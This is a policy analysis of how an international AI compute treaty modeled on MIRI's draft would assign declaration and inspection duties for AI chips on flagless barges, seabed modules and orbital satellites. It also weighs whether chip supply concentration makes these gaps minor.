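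The order of responsibility avoids nearly all double counting, because the host declares a data center on land and the operator's state declares one only when no host has a duty to. The treaty body could match any remaining duplicates by serial number. Double counting would matter more in a treaty that capped each country's total computing, since two governments might each say that a shared satellite belonged in the other's total. A treaty like MIRI's limits what people do with each cluster, so a duplicate entry is only a clerical problem.

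### Would Liberia have grounds to object?

Liberia could object that the United States was interfering with its exclusive jurisdiction over the barge. That objection would be reasonable if the treaty required the United States to "inspect" or "regulate" the barge. It would be much weaker if the treaty only required the United States to make its companies report the AI chips they own or operate, because that duty falls on people in an American office.

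The real conflict is over inspection. The owner could avoid that conflict by bringing the barge into a member's port once a year, where the port state can let inspectors aboard without asking Liberia. A member could make these visits a condition for approving the chips. Port visits wouldn't work for the modules off Brazil, which would have to be raised from the seabed with Brazil's permission. Inspectors would do better to count and seal the chips in those modules before installation.

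### Answering for hardware that nobody can inspect

Governments may be unwilling to sign a declaration for a machine they can't inspect. National Law Review observes that every major AI governance framework assumes someone can audit the system, and that this assumption fails in orbit. Sharma reports that several regulators privately admit that no existing inspection or seizure mechanism applies to computing in orbit.

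A treaty could require less certainty. Each entry could state its basis, such as a count by inspectors before launch, a signed report from the hardware, or only the operator's word. A state would break the treaty if it knowingly filed false information or failed to make its companies report, but not merely because an operator had deceived it despite reasonable checks.

Governments might settle for the operator's word every time. A deadline could prevent that. For example, any satellite launched more than a year after the treaty took effect might need an inspection before launch. A government that didn't want to answer for the satellite could refuse to license it. In the United States, this would probably take new legislation.

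MIRI's draft also requires chips to stay off if the technical body can't verify their use. An owner who wanted to run the satellite would therefore have a strong reason to help the government write a convincing declaration.

### Is the chip supply concentrated enough to make this a small problem?

One could object that all of this hardly matters, because a few companies control the supply of AI chips. According to Scher and colleagues, Nvidia designs the vast majority of AI chips, and TSMC makes around 90% of the most advanced processors that go into them. A single company builds the lithography machines needed to make these processors, and two or three dominate the specialized memory. If the governments with authority over these companies cooperated, a barge owner in a non-party state would find it very hard to get enough chips to fill the barge.

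This is a good argument that people from non-parties are fairly unlikely to run a flagless platform, at least at a size that matters. But it doesn't help much with the other cases, because the companies in them are American or bought from an American company. MIRI's draft would presume approval for their chip purchases. The chips leave the treaty's reach later, through a sale, a change of flag or an installation off a non-party's coast.

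The number of chips could also be very large. *The Impact of Computing Data Centres Orbiting Earth* reports that Blue Origin has filed for 51,600 satellites, in addition to SpaceX's million, and that SpaceX's filing specifies 100 gigawatts of new AI computing capacity per year. These plans may fail. Tokos (2026), in *Orbital data centers’ feasibility gap is a governance risk*, points to doubts about cooling large data centers in space, and notes that SpaceX relied on the idea anyway when it sold shares to the public. If the plans do fail, negotiators will have written only a few unneeded paragraphs of rules for satellites.

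The concentration may not last either. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that China has an emerging supply chain, and Ansari thinks the period in which a few manufacturers can serve as a control point is getting shorter. A treaty that relied on scarce chips instead of clear duties would weaken as more factories opened, and it would be harder to amend once companies had moved their data centers to the flags and registries that suited them.
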